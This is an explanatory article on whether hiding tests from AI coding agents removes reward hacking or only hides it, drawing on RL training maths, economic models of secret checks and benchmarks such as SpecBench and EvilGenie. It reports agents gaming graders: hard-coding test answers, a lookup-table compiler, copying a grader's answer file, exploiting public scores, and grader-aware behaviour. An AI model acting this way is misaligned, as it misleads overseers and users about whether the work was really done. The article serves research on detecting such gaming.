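# Whether concealed grading removes gaming dispositions or only hides them

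## Concealed grading and three ways an agent can respond

Concealed grading is the practice of withholding from an AI system some or all of the process that scores its work. It matters most for coding agents, which are language models that can read a software project, run commands in it and change its files. Developers train many of these agents by rewarding attempts that pass automatic tests, and some agents learn to pass the tests without doing what the user asked for. When developers hide the tests, an agent can't read them and write code to fit them. It may instead guess which tests will run, prepare for several possible ones, or simply do the task. Researchers disagree about whether hiding the tests changes what an agent is inclined to do or only what it has the chance to do.

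### From a test result to a training signal

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took the standard method for training on human preferences and replaced the reward model, a network that estimates how good an answer is, with a function that checks whether the answer is correct. A correct answer earned a fixed reward and any other answer earned nothing. For a coding agent, a test suite serves as that function.

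*Sandman* (2026) describes a production training system in which each task consists of an issue (a written bug report or request), a copy of the project from a fixed point in its history, an image of the machine to run it on, and tests. The agent works over many turns, running commands and editing files. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch and applies them to a clean copy of the project in a separate sandbox. In the pipeline of *Li²SAO* (2026), the trainer also restores the protected test files before running anything, so the agent's edits to those files don't affect the reward. The reward is 1 if every test that the bug had broken now passes and every test that passed before still passes, and 0 otherwise.

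The update then turns rewards into changes in the model's weights. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. *FC-SWE* (2026) gives one version of the arithmetic. Let $y_c$ be the result of attempt $c$, either 1 or 0, in a group of $G$ attempts. The baseline for that attempt is the average result of the others:

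$$b_c = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{d \neq c} y_d$$

The attempt's advantage is $(y_c - b_c)/(s_c + \epsilon)$, where $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the others' results and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the others all had the same result, the trainer skips the division. Training makes an attempt's steps more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

The formula uses only whether the attempt passed or failed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, points out that tests examine the final state of the project, so they cannot distinguish an agent that debugged the code from one that retrieved the original fix from leaked project history.

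### What a developer can conceal

In the most familiar form of concealed grading, the agent knows that tests will run after it finishes but cannot read them. Engineers call these held-out tests, in contrast to visible tests, which the agent can read or run while it works. Held-out tests can be hard to keep secret. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, draws on public test suites whose expected outputs an agent could copy into its program. The benchmark therefore also uses altered versions of the tests, such as Ethereum test cases with changed gas limits and balances, and runs the agent's code under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs.

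The tests stay secret only within a single attempt. Each pass or fail reveals at most one bit about them, but a training run contains many attempts. If test writers have habits, such as reusing the example from the issue, the model's weights can come to reflect those habits even though no test appeared in any attempt.

A developer can also hide the scoring rule, which converts the results of checks into a reward. An agent that knew the rule in *Li²SAO* would know that passing nine tests out of ten earns no reward. Under the rule in *SWE-Master* (2026), when a run exhausts its budget, the trainer submits whatever the agent has written so far and multiplies the resulting reward by a set factor. When another language model is the judge, the scoring rule is the judge's rubric, and an agent could know that a judge will read its code without knowing the rubric's criteria.

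Last, a developer can try to hide that grading is happening at all, which is harder than leaving it out of the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes. These included episodes where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) bets that a reader could tell his everyday prompts from benchmark and training prompts with almost perfect accuracy. He did not test this, but an agent has the same clues as that reader.

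### Hacks, dispositions and lack of skill

Reward hacking means obtaining a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines it almost the same way, as shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements while violating its objective. Whether a solution is a hack depends on what the person who set the task intended. NIST, the US standards institute, takes that position on cheating in evaluations and does not try to establish whether the model understood that its solution was not allowed. A hack in this sense is an event that a reviewer can point to in a patch.

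A gaming disposition is a lasting tendency to pursue the score when it differs from what the task-giver wants. An agent can have one even when it has no opportunity to act on it. A single hack is weak evidence of this disposition, and hacking that carries over to new settings is better evidence. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to hack in a small arithmetic-and-code environment went on to exploit coding benchmarks they had not trained on. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two open-weight models trained on hackable coding environments also cheated elsewhere, for instance in a chess evaluation, but the tendency generalised only partially.

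Reward-seeking is different again. Højmark and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. No hack need follow: a reward-seeker that believes the grader rewards honest work will do honest work. Conversely, a model can hack without seeking reward. The example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same group, is a model that always adds a "skip" marker to difficult tests, out of a narrow habit and without any reasoning about reward. (Metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt, overlaps with reward-seeking, though either can occur without the other.)

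Nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which stay the same whatever the context, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to new evidence. If an agent has a reflex of copying visible test values into its code, hiding the tests leaves it with no values to copy. An agent that pursues reward flexibly can instead guess what the tests check and write code to fit that guess.

An agent may also lack skill, which can produce the same test results as gaming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests that combine the same features. Less capable models show larger gaps. Gaming would produce that pattern, but so would an agent that built each feature in good faith and could not get them to work together.

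### One task, three responses

In an invented example, an agent receives this issue: "The booking form accepts 31 February 2026. It should accept only dates that exist. Please also add a line to the changelog." The agent has to write a function, `is_valid`, and cannot see the tests.

One response is grader inference, which means working out from context which checks are likely to run. Whoever wrote the tests probably took the date from the issue and added an ordinary date to make sure that the form still works. Code that satisfies that guess can be very short:

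```python
def is_valid(day, month, year):
    return (day, month) != (31, 2)
```

An agent less sure of its guess can hedge, spreading its effort over several checks that might run. Test writers like the ends of short months, and they like leap years:

```python
def is_valid(day, month, year):
    if (day, month) == (29, 2):
        return year % 4 == 0
    return (day, month) not in {(30, 2), (31, 2), (31, 4),
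                                (31, 6), (31, 9), (31, 11)}
```

This version is right for almost any date a customer would enter. It still accepts 32 January and 29 February 2100, and the second doesn't exist because most century years are not leap years.

The third response is to pursue the task intent, which is what the person who set the task wants done, including any part that no check covers. Here, the agent would consult the calendar and write the changelog line.

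```python
from datetime import date

def is_valid(day, month, year):
    try:
        date(year, month, day)
        return True
    except ValueError:
        return False
```

### Why the score cannot separate them

Suppose two hidden tests require the function to reject 31 February 2026 and accept 14 May 2026. All three programs pass. Group them with a fourth attempt that left the bug in place. For each passing program, two of the other three attempts pass and one fails, so its baseline is 2/3 and its reward is 1/3 above that. Dividing by the same spread gives all three the same advantage. The failed attempt gets −1. Training therefore discourages the model from leaving the bug in place and equally reinforces the one-line trick, the list of likely dates and the calendar.

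If the fourth attempt had also passed, every advantage would be zero. *CUA-SWE* (2026) keeps such groups in the batch with zero advantage. A model that successfully games its hidden tests on every attempt therefore receives no correction from that task.

Better tests help: a test for 31 April would catch the one-liner, and adding 29 February 2100 would leave only the calendar version passing. But the three responses are reasons for writing a program, and different reasons can produce the same program. An agent that expected a thorough examiner would also write the calendar version, through grader inference, and its patch would match the honest one character for character. Højmark and colleagues make the general point that a reward-seeking policy that correctly anticipates the grader earns high reward, so training cannot penalise the underlying strategy. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral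 selection model*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, extends this to a wider set of motives. A model that wants reward for its own sake, a model that wants to survive training for some later purpose, and a model with a patchwork of habits that happen to score well can all behave identically in training and then behave differently in deployment.

The tie holds only where the guess is right, and over thousands of varied tasks a policy that guesses wrong more often will earn less reward. Even when two behaviors have equal advantage, one can grow faster than the other, because training reinforces most often whatever the model already does most often. If the model readily produces the one-line trick, a tie is enough to keep it in use.

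### What could tell them apart

The easiest evidence to collect comes from requirements that no check covers. In the date example, a researcher could look at the changelog after training, or test how the code handles 32 January. An agent that does only what it guesses the tests cover has no reason to attend to either. This evidence can mislead in both directions, because a careless but well-meaning agent may forget the changelog, and a cautious hedger may write the entry in case a judge model reads it.

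Changing what the agent believes about the grader is a more direct way to test why it acts as it does. Suppose the agent comes to believe that its training graders give higher marks to code with single quotation marks, while its users prefer double ones. An agent working for the user has no reason to switch to single quotes. Højmark and colleagues built their measurement on this idea and found that the conflict between the two preferences has to be explicit. If the agent learns only the grader's preference, it may infer that users share it and adopt the style for their sake.

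A third source is behaviour where nobody is grading. A reward-seeker has no approval to track there, so it loses what kept its behaviour close to what its developers intended. The reports so far conflict. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Nostalgebraist uses that model almost daily and says he has not seen it cheat. When a respondent to his essay objected that models reward hack fairly regularly in everyday coding, he granted that this was plausible in general but stood by his own experience. A model that behaves well in ungraded work may still have a gaming disposition that switches on when the setting looks like a test, which is close to what his essay proposes.

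### The case for hiding the checks

The clearest benefit of concealment is that it removes the opportunity to fit known checks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. With full access to tests in which one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access recovered the performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still write special cases for the inputs they could see.

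The near-zero figure is weaker evidence about an agent's inclination to game tests than it looks. An agent that cannot read a test demanding a wrong answer is very unlikely to produce that answer, even if it is inclined to game the test. Also, Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiment does not show the effect of training with concealed tests.

In training, the argument depends on how each update changes the model. *ReSyn* (2026) summarises the objective of RLVR as making rewarded solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. In *Countdown-Code*, hacks made up only about 1.2% of the examples that the models first learned to imitate, yet reinforcement learning amplified the habit until the test-based reward was rising while the share of correct answers collapsed. The habit grew because hacks earned reward. If hidden checks stop hacks from earning it, training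 does not amplify the habit in this way, and each time the agent tries a hack and fails while another attempt succeeds, the update makes the hack less likely. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds general agreement that tests and environments that are harder to exploit reduce reward hacking.

This pressure acts only on what the agent tries, so a tendency that stays dormant for lack of opportunity produces no failed attempts for the update to discourage. The most hopeful version of the argument therefore depends on more than secrecy. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay suggests that complex graders and realistic prompts make guessing so unreliable that the easiest way to score well is to do reasonable things the user would want. An agent trained to that point would write the calendar version of `is_valid` and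 add the changelog line. If it did so only because guessing had stopped working, it could go back to the one-liner once the tests became predictable again.

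## What economic models say about hidden checks

Economists studied hidden checks long before anyone trained coding agents, mostly in schools, hospitals and policing. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to learn the whole syllabus if they did not know which part would be tested. Ederer and colleagues also describe gaming under a public scoring rule. U.S. News published the formula for its law school rankings, and law schools cut full-time student numbers to raise their median test scores and created make-work jobs for their graduates.

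Bentham's argument works even if the candidate cares only about passing. The economic models similarly treat the agent's goals as fixed and show how much good behaviour an examiner can get from the agent through secrecy alone.

### When to announce the check

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared a student deciding what to learn with a driver deciding whether to speed. In his model, the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. If students find learning hard, the school should announce exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard suits abler students. Secrecy spreads limited enforcement thinly, so a driver who faces a small chance of a fine on every mile may speed on all of them, whereas one who knows where the patrol car is will at least slow down there. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random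 Crackdowns*, likewise found that police who want to minimise crime may do best to concentrate surveillance in intermittent bursts.

An invented coding task makes the trade-off exact. The task has ten requirements, and the developer will check one of them after the agent finishes. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, and covering a requirement costs the agent $c$. Let $p_i$ be the probability, in the agent's view, that the developer checks requirement $i$. An agent that covers a set $S$ of requirements then expects

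$$\sum_{i \in S} (p_i - c).$$

The agent covers each requirement for which $p_i$ is greater than $c$ and leaves out the rest. The table gives the results for two values of the cost $c$. The chance of passing assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct.

| Cost $c$ | What the agent believes | Requirements covered | Chance of passing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | It knows which one | 1 | 100% | 0.96 |
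| 0.04 | All ten equally likely | 10 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 0.04 | Three at 0.25 each, seven sharing 0.25 | 3 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 0.15 | It knows which one | 1 | 100% | 0.85 |
| 0.15 | All ten equally likely | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.15 | Three at 0.25 each, seven sharing 0.25 | 3 | 75% | 0.30 |

At the lower cost, hiding the check works as Bentham hoped. The agent covers all ten requirements, and its patch looks like the work of an agent that follows the user's intent. But this depends on the agent having no good guess about what will be checked. Once it thinks three requirements are more likely to be checked than the others, each of the other seven has a probability of about 0.036, just under the cost of covering it, so the agent drops all seven. It then fails the check a quarter of the time, but its expected payoff is still slightly higher than the thorough agent's because it saves the cost of covering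 seven requirements.

When each requirement takes more effort to meet, secrecy backfires. No single requirement is likely enough to be checked to justify the effort, so the agent does nothing. The developer would have done better to announce one check and get at least that requirement met.

### When two checks must both pass

Coding graders usually run many tests and withhold the reward unless every one passes. To see what this does to hedging, suppose that the developer draws two different requirements at random and that the agent must have covered both. With $m$ requirements covered, the chance of passing is

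$$\frac{m}{10} \times \frac{m-1}{9} = \frac{m(m-1)}{90}.$$

Covering the first requirement now adds nothing to the agent's chance of passing, because one covered requirement can never satisfy two checks. Covering the tenth adds 20 percentage points. An agent that covers five of the ten requirements has a 22% chance of passing, compared with 50% under the single check.

If all pairs are equally likely, partial coverage is never the best choice, and for both values of $c$ in the table, the worst choice is a partial one. When $c$ is 0.04, the worst choice is to cover two requirements, which loses about 0.06 on average, while covering none earns zero and covering all ten earns 0.60. When $c$ is 0.15, the worst choice is to cover seven, and the best is to cover none. As with one check, the agent does the whole task when $c$ is below 0.10 and gives up when it is above.

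A second check also makes guessing less worthwhile. Suppose the agent puts probability 0.25 on each of three requirements, and the developer draws the second check in proportion to the probabilities that remain. The chance that both checks fall among those three is 50%. Covering only those three is then worth 0.38, against 0.60 for covering everything, so the agent goes back to doing the whole task. But if the three have probability 0.30 each, both checks fall among them 77% of the time, and covering only those three is worth 0.65, which again does better than covering everything. More checks therefore raise the accuracy an agent needs before guessing is worthwhile, but they don't deter an agent that can guess accurately enough.

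### Balancing two tasks under a secret pay rule

Ederer and colleagues modelled an employer who wants a worker to divide effort fairly evenly between two tasks. The worker knows which task is easier for him, but the employer doesn't. A unit of effort on the harder task is $\lambda$ times as burdensome to him as a unit on the easier one ($\lambda > 1$). If the employer pays the same known rate for both, the worker puts all his effort into the easier task.

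An employer who knew which task each worker found harder could solve the problem by paying more for that task. If she doesn't know, offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve it, because a contract that pays extra for task 2, to compensate workers who find it hard, is even more attractive to workers who find it easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear pay rules can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

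In their opaque scheme, the employer commits to a coin toss between two pay rules. One rule pays $\beta$ per unit of measured performance on task 1 and $k\beta$ on task 2, with $k$ less than 1, and the other reverses the rates. The worker knows both rules and the odds, but he has to choose his efforts before he learns which rule applies. Uneven effort exposes him to a gamble on his wage. A worker who dislikes risk insures himself by shifting some effort to the harder task, which is hedging in its textbook form. When he works on both tasks, the gap between his effort on the easier task, $\bar e$, and on the harder one, $\underline e$, is

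$$\bar e - \underline e = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)} \ln\!\left(\frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda}\right),$$

where $r$ measures his aversion to risk.

How the worker splits his effort depends heavily on $r$. Suppose, for example, that the harder task costs 20% more, $\beta$ is 1, and $k$ is 0, so that only one of the tasks will pay. When $r$ is 4, the worker puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. When $r$ is 1, he puts in 0.31 and 0.12. When $r$ is below about 0.4, he puts no effort into the harder task, even though he doesn't know which task will pay.

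Secrecy also costs the employer money, because she has to compensate the worker for the extra risk. A known rule is better for her if she can tell which task he finds easier, if he is not risk-averse enough, or if she doesn't care much about balance. Secrecy is better for her when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task and balance matters enough to her. In *Opaque Contracts* (2023), by contrast, the value of opacity shrinks to zero as agents become more risk-averse, because they demand higher pay for the uncertainty. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes work on classifiers that people try to game, in which hiding the decision rule can either raise or lower prediction error.

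The agent in the ten-requirement task has no aversion to risk and covers all ten requirements when $c$ is 0.04, while a worker with no aversion to risk ignores the harder task. They behave differently because the worker can always earn more by putting more effort into the easier task. A coding agent that has already handled 31 February gains nothing by handling it again, so it can improve its chances only by moving on to another requirement. Pass/fail tests resemble the ten-requirement task in this respect. A grader that rewarded ever faster code would be closer to the employer's problem, since an agent could keep adding to its score on speed alone.

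### What plays the part of cost in training

A test suite that gives a reward of 1 or 0 does not penalize an agent for effort. If $c$ were zero, the agent in the example would cover every requirement that had any chance of being checked. But several features of training do discourage effort, and none of them reflects how much a requirement matters to the user.

Some developers penalize length directly. *SmartThinker* (2026) notes that most methods for making reasoning more efficient with GRPO use a reward that combines accuracy with response length. Such a reward penalizes the text an agent needs to handle each additional requirement. A step limit has a similar effect, particularly if the trainer reduces the reward for runs that reach it, as in *SWE-Master*.

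Training can also penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives the standard GRPO objective, which subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the employer's pay rate.) If the reference model writes a thorough patch once in a thousand attempts, making thorough patches nearly certain incurs a penalty of about $6.9\beta$. If it already writes one half the time, the penalty is about $0.7\beta$. The penalty for reaching the same thoroughness can therefore be about ten times larger for one model than for another.

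*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the model that best satisfies a version of this objective at each step. The probability of an output $o$ in response to a prompt $q$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q) \times \begin{cases} e^{\omega^{+}/\beta} & \text{if } o \text{ passes} \\ e^{-\omega^{-}/\beta} & \text{if } o \text{ fails,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and the weights $\omega^{+}$ and $\omega^{-}$ depend on the current pass rate. Every passing output gets the same multiplier. If the reference model writes a hundred narrow patches for each thorough one, and both kinds pass, the ratio is still a hundred to one after the update. Lazear's high-cost learner thus has a rough counterpart in a model that seldom produces the thorough solution to begin with, and concealment may get little from such a model.

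### Whether risk aversion has a counterpart

The insurance motive in the employer's problem does not apply to a single pass/fail reward. Ederer and colleagues make this point in a footnote about an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx, in which effort changes the probability of a good result instead of its size. In that model, randomising the pay rule gives even a risk-averse agent no reason to balance its efforts. With only two possible rewards, the agent cannot insure itself by securing a middling one, so, leaving costs aside, it prefers whichever patch is more likely to pass.

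The training algorithm can still treat risk unevenly across tasks. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, maximises the average probability of a correct answer, while GRPO maximises something close to the average of $\arcsin(\sqrt{p})$, where $p$ is the probability of success on a given question. This function is concave below $p = 0.5$ and convex above it, so GRPO is somewhat risk-averse on tasks the model mostly fails and somewhat risk-seeking on tasks it mostly passes. For example, GRPO favours pass rates of 30% on each of two tasks over 10% on one and 50% on the other, but it favours 50% and 90% over 70% on each. On any one task, though, a higher pass rate is always better, so this gives the agent no reason to hedge beyond what improves its chance of passing.

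One part of the economic case against secrecy also doesn't apply to AI training. The worker can turn down a risky contract, so the employer has to pay him extra to accept it. An AI model in training can't refuse, so developers can make its reward as uncertain as they like without compensating it. However, a reward that depends on a random draw is a noisier guide to which attempt was better.

### What repeated training reveals

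Hidden checks can keep two things secret: the odds that each requirement will be checked, and the outcome of a particular draw. The employer in the opaque scheme hides only the outcome. Her worker knows the exact odds, so he would learn nothing useful by repeating the job many times.

A hidden test suite is easier to game if it regularly favours certain requirements. Suppose that three of the ten requirements each have a 0.25 chance of being tested, and that the agent makes 100 attempts at each requirement, covering only that one. It passes about 25 times with a favoured requirement and about 4 times with any of the others, so a thousand attempts are enough to reveal the pattern. Training updates can fit the model to this pattern without the model keeping a tally, and models can also reason explicitly about the likely checks, as one did in an OpenAI training run. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium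 under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies the economics of distorted effort to AI alignment, goes further and treats the structure of the performance metric as uniquely transparent in this field.

Repetition can also correct an agent's wrong guess about which requirements will be checked. If the agent covers only its three favoured requirements but the developer draws one of the ten with equal probability, the agent passes only 30% of the time, and updates will reinforce any attempt that covered more. An even draw, which is one aim of randomising tests during training, leaves no pattern to learn among the listed requirements. But if the developer never checks the changelog, the agent can learn that skipping it carries no penalty, however random the other checks are.

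An examiner who looks at the work before choosing what to check can do better than one who chooses at random. In an earlier version of their article, Ederer and colleagues let the employer see the worker's results before choosing which pay rule to apply. The gap in effort shrank further, because neglecting a task made the employer more likely to choose the rule that rewarded it more highly. In the ten-requirement example, a developer who read each patch and then tested something it had left out would pass only complete patches. At a cost of 0.04, the agent would cover all ten requirements whatever it had guessed, but the developer would have to notice what was missing.

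In all these models, concealment changes what the agent believes about the checks but not its objective. The same agent covers ten requirements for an expected payoff of 0.60 while the check is hidden, and only one for 0.96 once the check leaks. But economists assume that the worker's preferences stay fixed, whereas reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. A model that covers all ten requirements over thousands of tasks might acquire a habit of thoroughness that persists after the checks are revealed, or it might only get better at judging when thoroughness will be rewarded.

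## Coding agents scored on tests they cannot see: SpecBench and related benchmarks

The economic models specify what the agent wants, but a researcher studying a real coding agent has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. One way to try is to score the finished program on tests the agent never saw. *SpecBench*, released by Zhao and colleagues in May 2026, does this with programs far longer than the date-checking function in the first section.

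### How SpecBench works

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete system from a written specification and some starter code. The reference versions of these systems range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. The agent can run a suite of visible tests as it works. After it finishes, Zhao and colleagues run a second suite that it has never seen. The reference versions pass both suites, so a perfect score is possible.

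The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. In the SQL database task, the visible tests separately check whether the database can select data, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might use a single query to join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by department and keep only some of the groups. The specification requires such combinations and includes a warning that the finished system will face them. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a program that truly meets the specification should pass both suites. Their reward hacking gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, and they treat any positive gap as reward hacking.

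A search program repeatedly prompted the agents for improvements. One search method, AIDE, explores several branches and builds on the version with the highest visible score. Another follows a single chain of revisions, and a third does the same but keeps the best version so far.

### What the agents built

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model or search method Zhao and colleagues used. Their scores on the held-out tests varied much more. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under all three search methods.

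Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's length (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

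This trend may arise partly because the visible tests cover the longer programs more thinly. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, but the long reference programs contain about nine times as much code. That is roughly ten visible tests per thousand lines for the short tasks and one per thousand for the long ones.

The most blatant hack came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it submitted looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the lookup-table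 version because its visible score was higher.

On the SQL database task, one program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns a query was using, so after a join, the grouping code could not find the columns the join had added. Zhao and colleagues count the 65-point gap as reward hacking but say the agent was not deliberately hacking. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, they found deliberate exploits were rare and failures like this one were much more common.

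### Gaming or lack of skill

A programmer might write the SQL program this way because they wanted only to pass the visible tests, or because they wanted to build a working database but didn't know how to design it. For this reason, *Countdown-Code* counted a program that failed a hidden test as a hack only after another model had checked it for copied test values and similar tricks.

Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. As the first section noted, the weaker models' larger gaps may reflect a lack of skill.

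The warning about combined use is further evidence that the agents lacked skill. The specification said combinations would matter, so an agent trying to guess the hidden tests had good reason to prepare for them, yet large gaps remained. The agents may also have concentrated on the visible tests because those gave immediate feedback. That could be gaming, but an honest programmer can also neglect a fault that no test has revealed.

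Zhao and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations when they made some tests of combined features visible. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could handle combinations once it had tests for them. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, probably because the combinations were hard to build. Even the SQL result doesn't settle what the agent was trying to do, because a failing test could prompt a fix either from an agent seeking a higher score or from an honest agent that hadn't known about the fault.

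A gap can also appear when nobody has tried to pass SpecBench's visible tests. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Opus 4.6 had developed against a different test suite, under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that accepts two. The suite used during development contained no tests of this kind.

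Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, because the model had worked towards a test suite that left out part of the C language. But the people who chose the suite had overlooked the same part, so the result looks more like an oversight than a trick. SpecBench's visible tests for this task cover features of valid programs, while 61 of its 299 held-out tests check whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. An agent whose compiler handled every combination of valid C features but never rejected an invalid program would still have a gap of about 20 points.

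### Checking the hidden tests against human review

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares held-out tests with other ways of detecting hacks. The benchmark, first released in November 2025, uses 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agent can read and edit the test files, so it has many chances to cheat. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent. They also had language models judge the finished code, and they reviewed the suspicious cases themselves.

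The researchers collected one submission from each of three commercial coding agents on the 145 problems with clear specifications. Nine of the 435 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Four of the nine were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three used heuristics, which work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general, and only two were clear hacks. According to the paper's tables, the held-out tests missed three other hacks. Two of those programs failed the visible tests as well, and in the third case the agent altered the test script even though its solution was correct.

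Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones. Gabor and colleagues had drawn the held-out tests at random from the same suite as the visible tests, so both sets were likely to omit the same kinds of input. SpecBench avoids this problem by using held-out tests that differ from the visible ones, but this also makes legitimate programs more likely to fail.

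A language model that read the problem and the submitted code did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught all the confirmed hacks and raised one false alarm, and the held-out tests added little to its verdicts. However, the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and Gabor and colleagues did not review every submission that all the detectors had passed. Contest solutions are also short, and Zhong and colleagues, who built ImpossibleBench, found that such judges did much worse on real software projects.

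The other nine problems were ambiguous. Their tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, so an honest solution could fail. Codex hard-coded test answers on four of these nine problems and one of the 145 clear ones. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Both agents cheated much more often when honest work was unlikely to pass, so lack of skill may itself lead an agent to cheat. The two explanations can therefore apply to the same program.

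Held-out tests can also miss cheating that produces the right answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) scored correctness separately from conduct, using logs of the commands each agent ran and the files it opened. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records. It found the answers in a file belonging to the grader and copied them. Its output passed the hidden correctness check, and only the log of its actions revealed the shortcut.

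### When users demand a higher public score

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, looked for exploitation directly in the agents' code. They gave 13 agents 34 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle, a data science competition website. In each task, the agent had to train a predictive model. Its working directory contained the correct answers for a public evaluation set, while a private set remained hidden. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

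Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the agent had used the public answers as a shortcut, for example by copying them or training on them. It found exploitation in 403 of the 1,326 runs (the paper's conclusion gives 462). When people checked a sample of its judgements, 92% matched the majority human verdict, and most of the errors were missed exploits.

More capable agents exploited the public score more often. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by their results on the private set and by their exploitation rates. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30, where 1 would mean that they matched exactly.

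The 13 agents came from only four model families, so this correlation may partly reflect differences in how companies train their models. GPT models exploited the score in 61% of runs and Claude models in 27%, while Llama models and DeepSeek R1 did so rarely or never. Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model, shows how much training can matter. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, whose further training relied on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The rest of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

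Some agents may also have thought that using the public answers was allowed. The default instructions did not forbid it, and the user kept asking for a higher public score. Chen and colleagues tested different instructions on a small subset, with 12 runs for each version. All 12 runs were exploitative under the default instructions, compared with nine when the prompt described the answers as part of a held-out test split and one when it explicitly banned using them for training, tuning or direct prediction.

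An exploit does not always leave a large gap between public and private scores. On a task to convert written Russian into its spoken form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and reached 100% accuracy on the public set and 97% on the private set. When the instructions banned the shortcut, it worked honestly and scored 97% on both. The gap from copying was only three points because the model's honest method already worked well. The table compares this case with three SpecBench programs.

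| Program | Visible or public score | Held-out or private score | Gap in points | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, final version | 97% | 0% | 97 | Stored the answers to the visible tests |
| C compiler, earlier version | 53% | 43% | 10 | Wrote a genuine compiler |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Built each feature separately |
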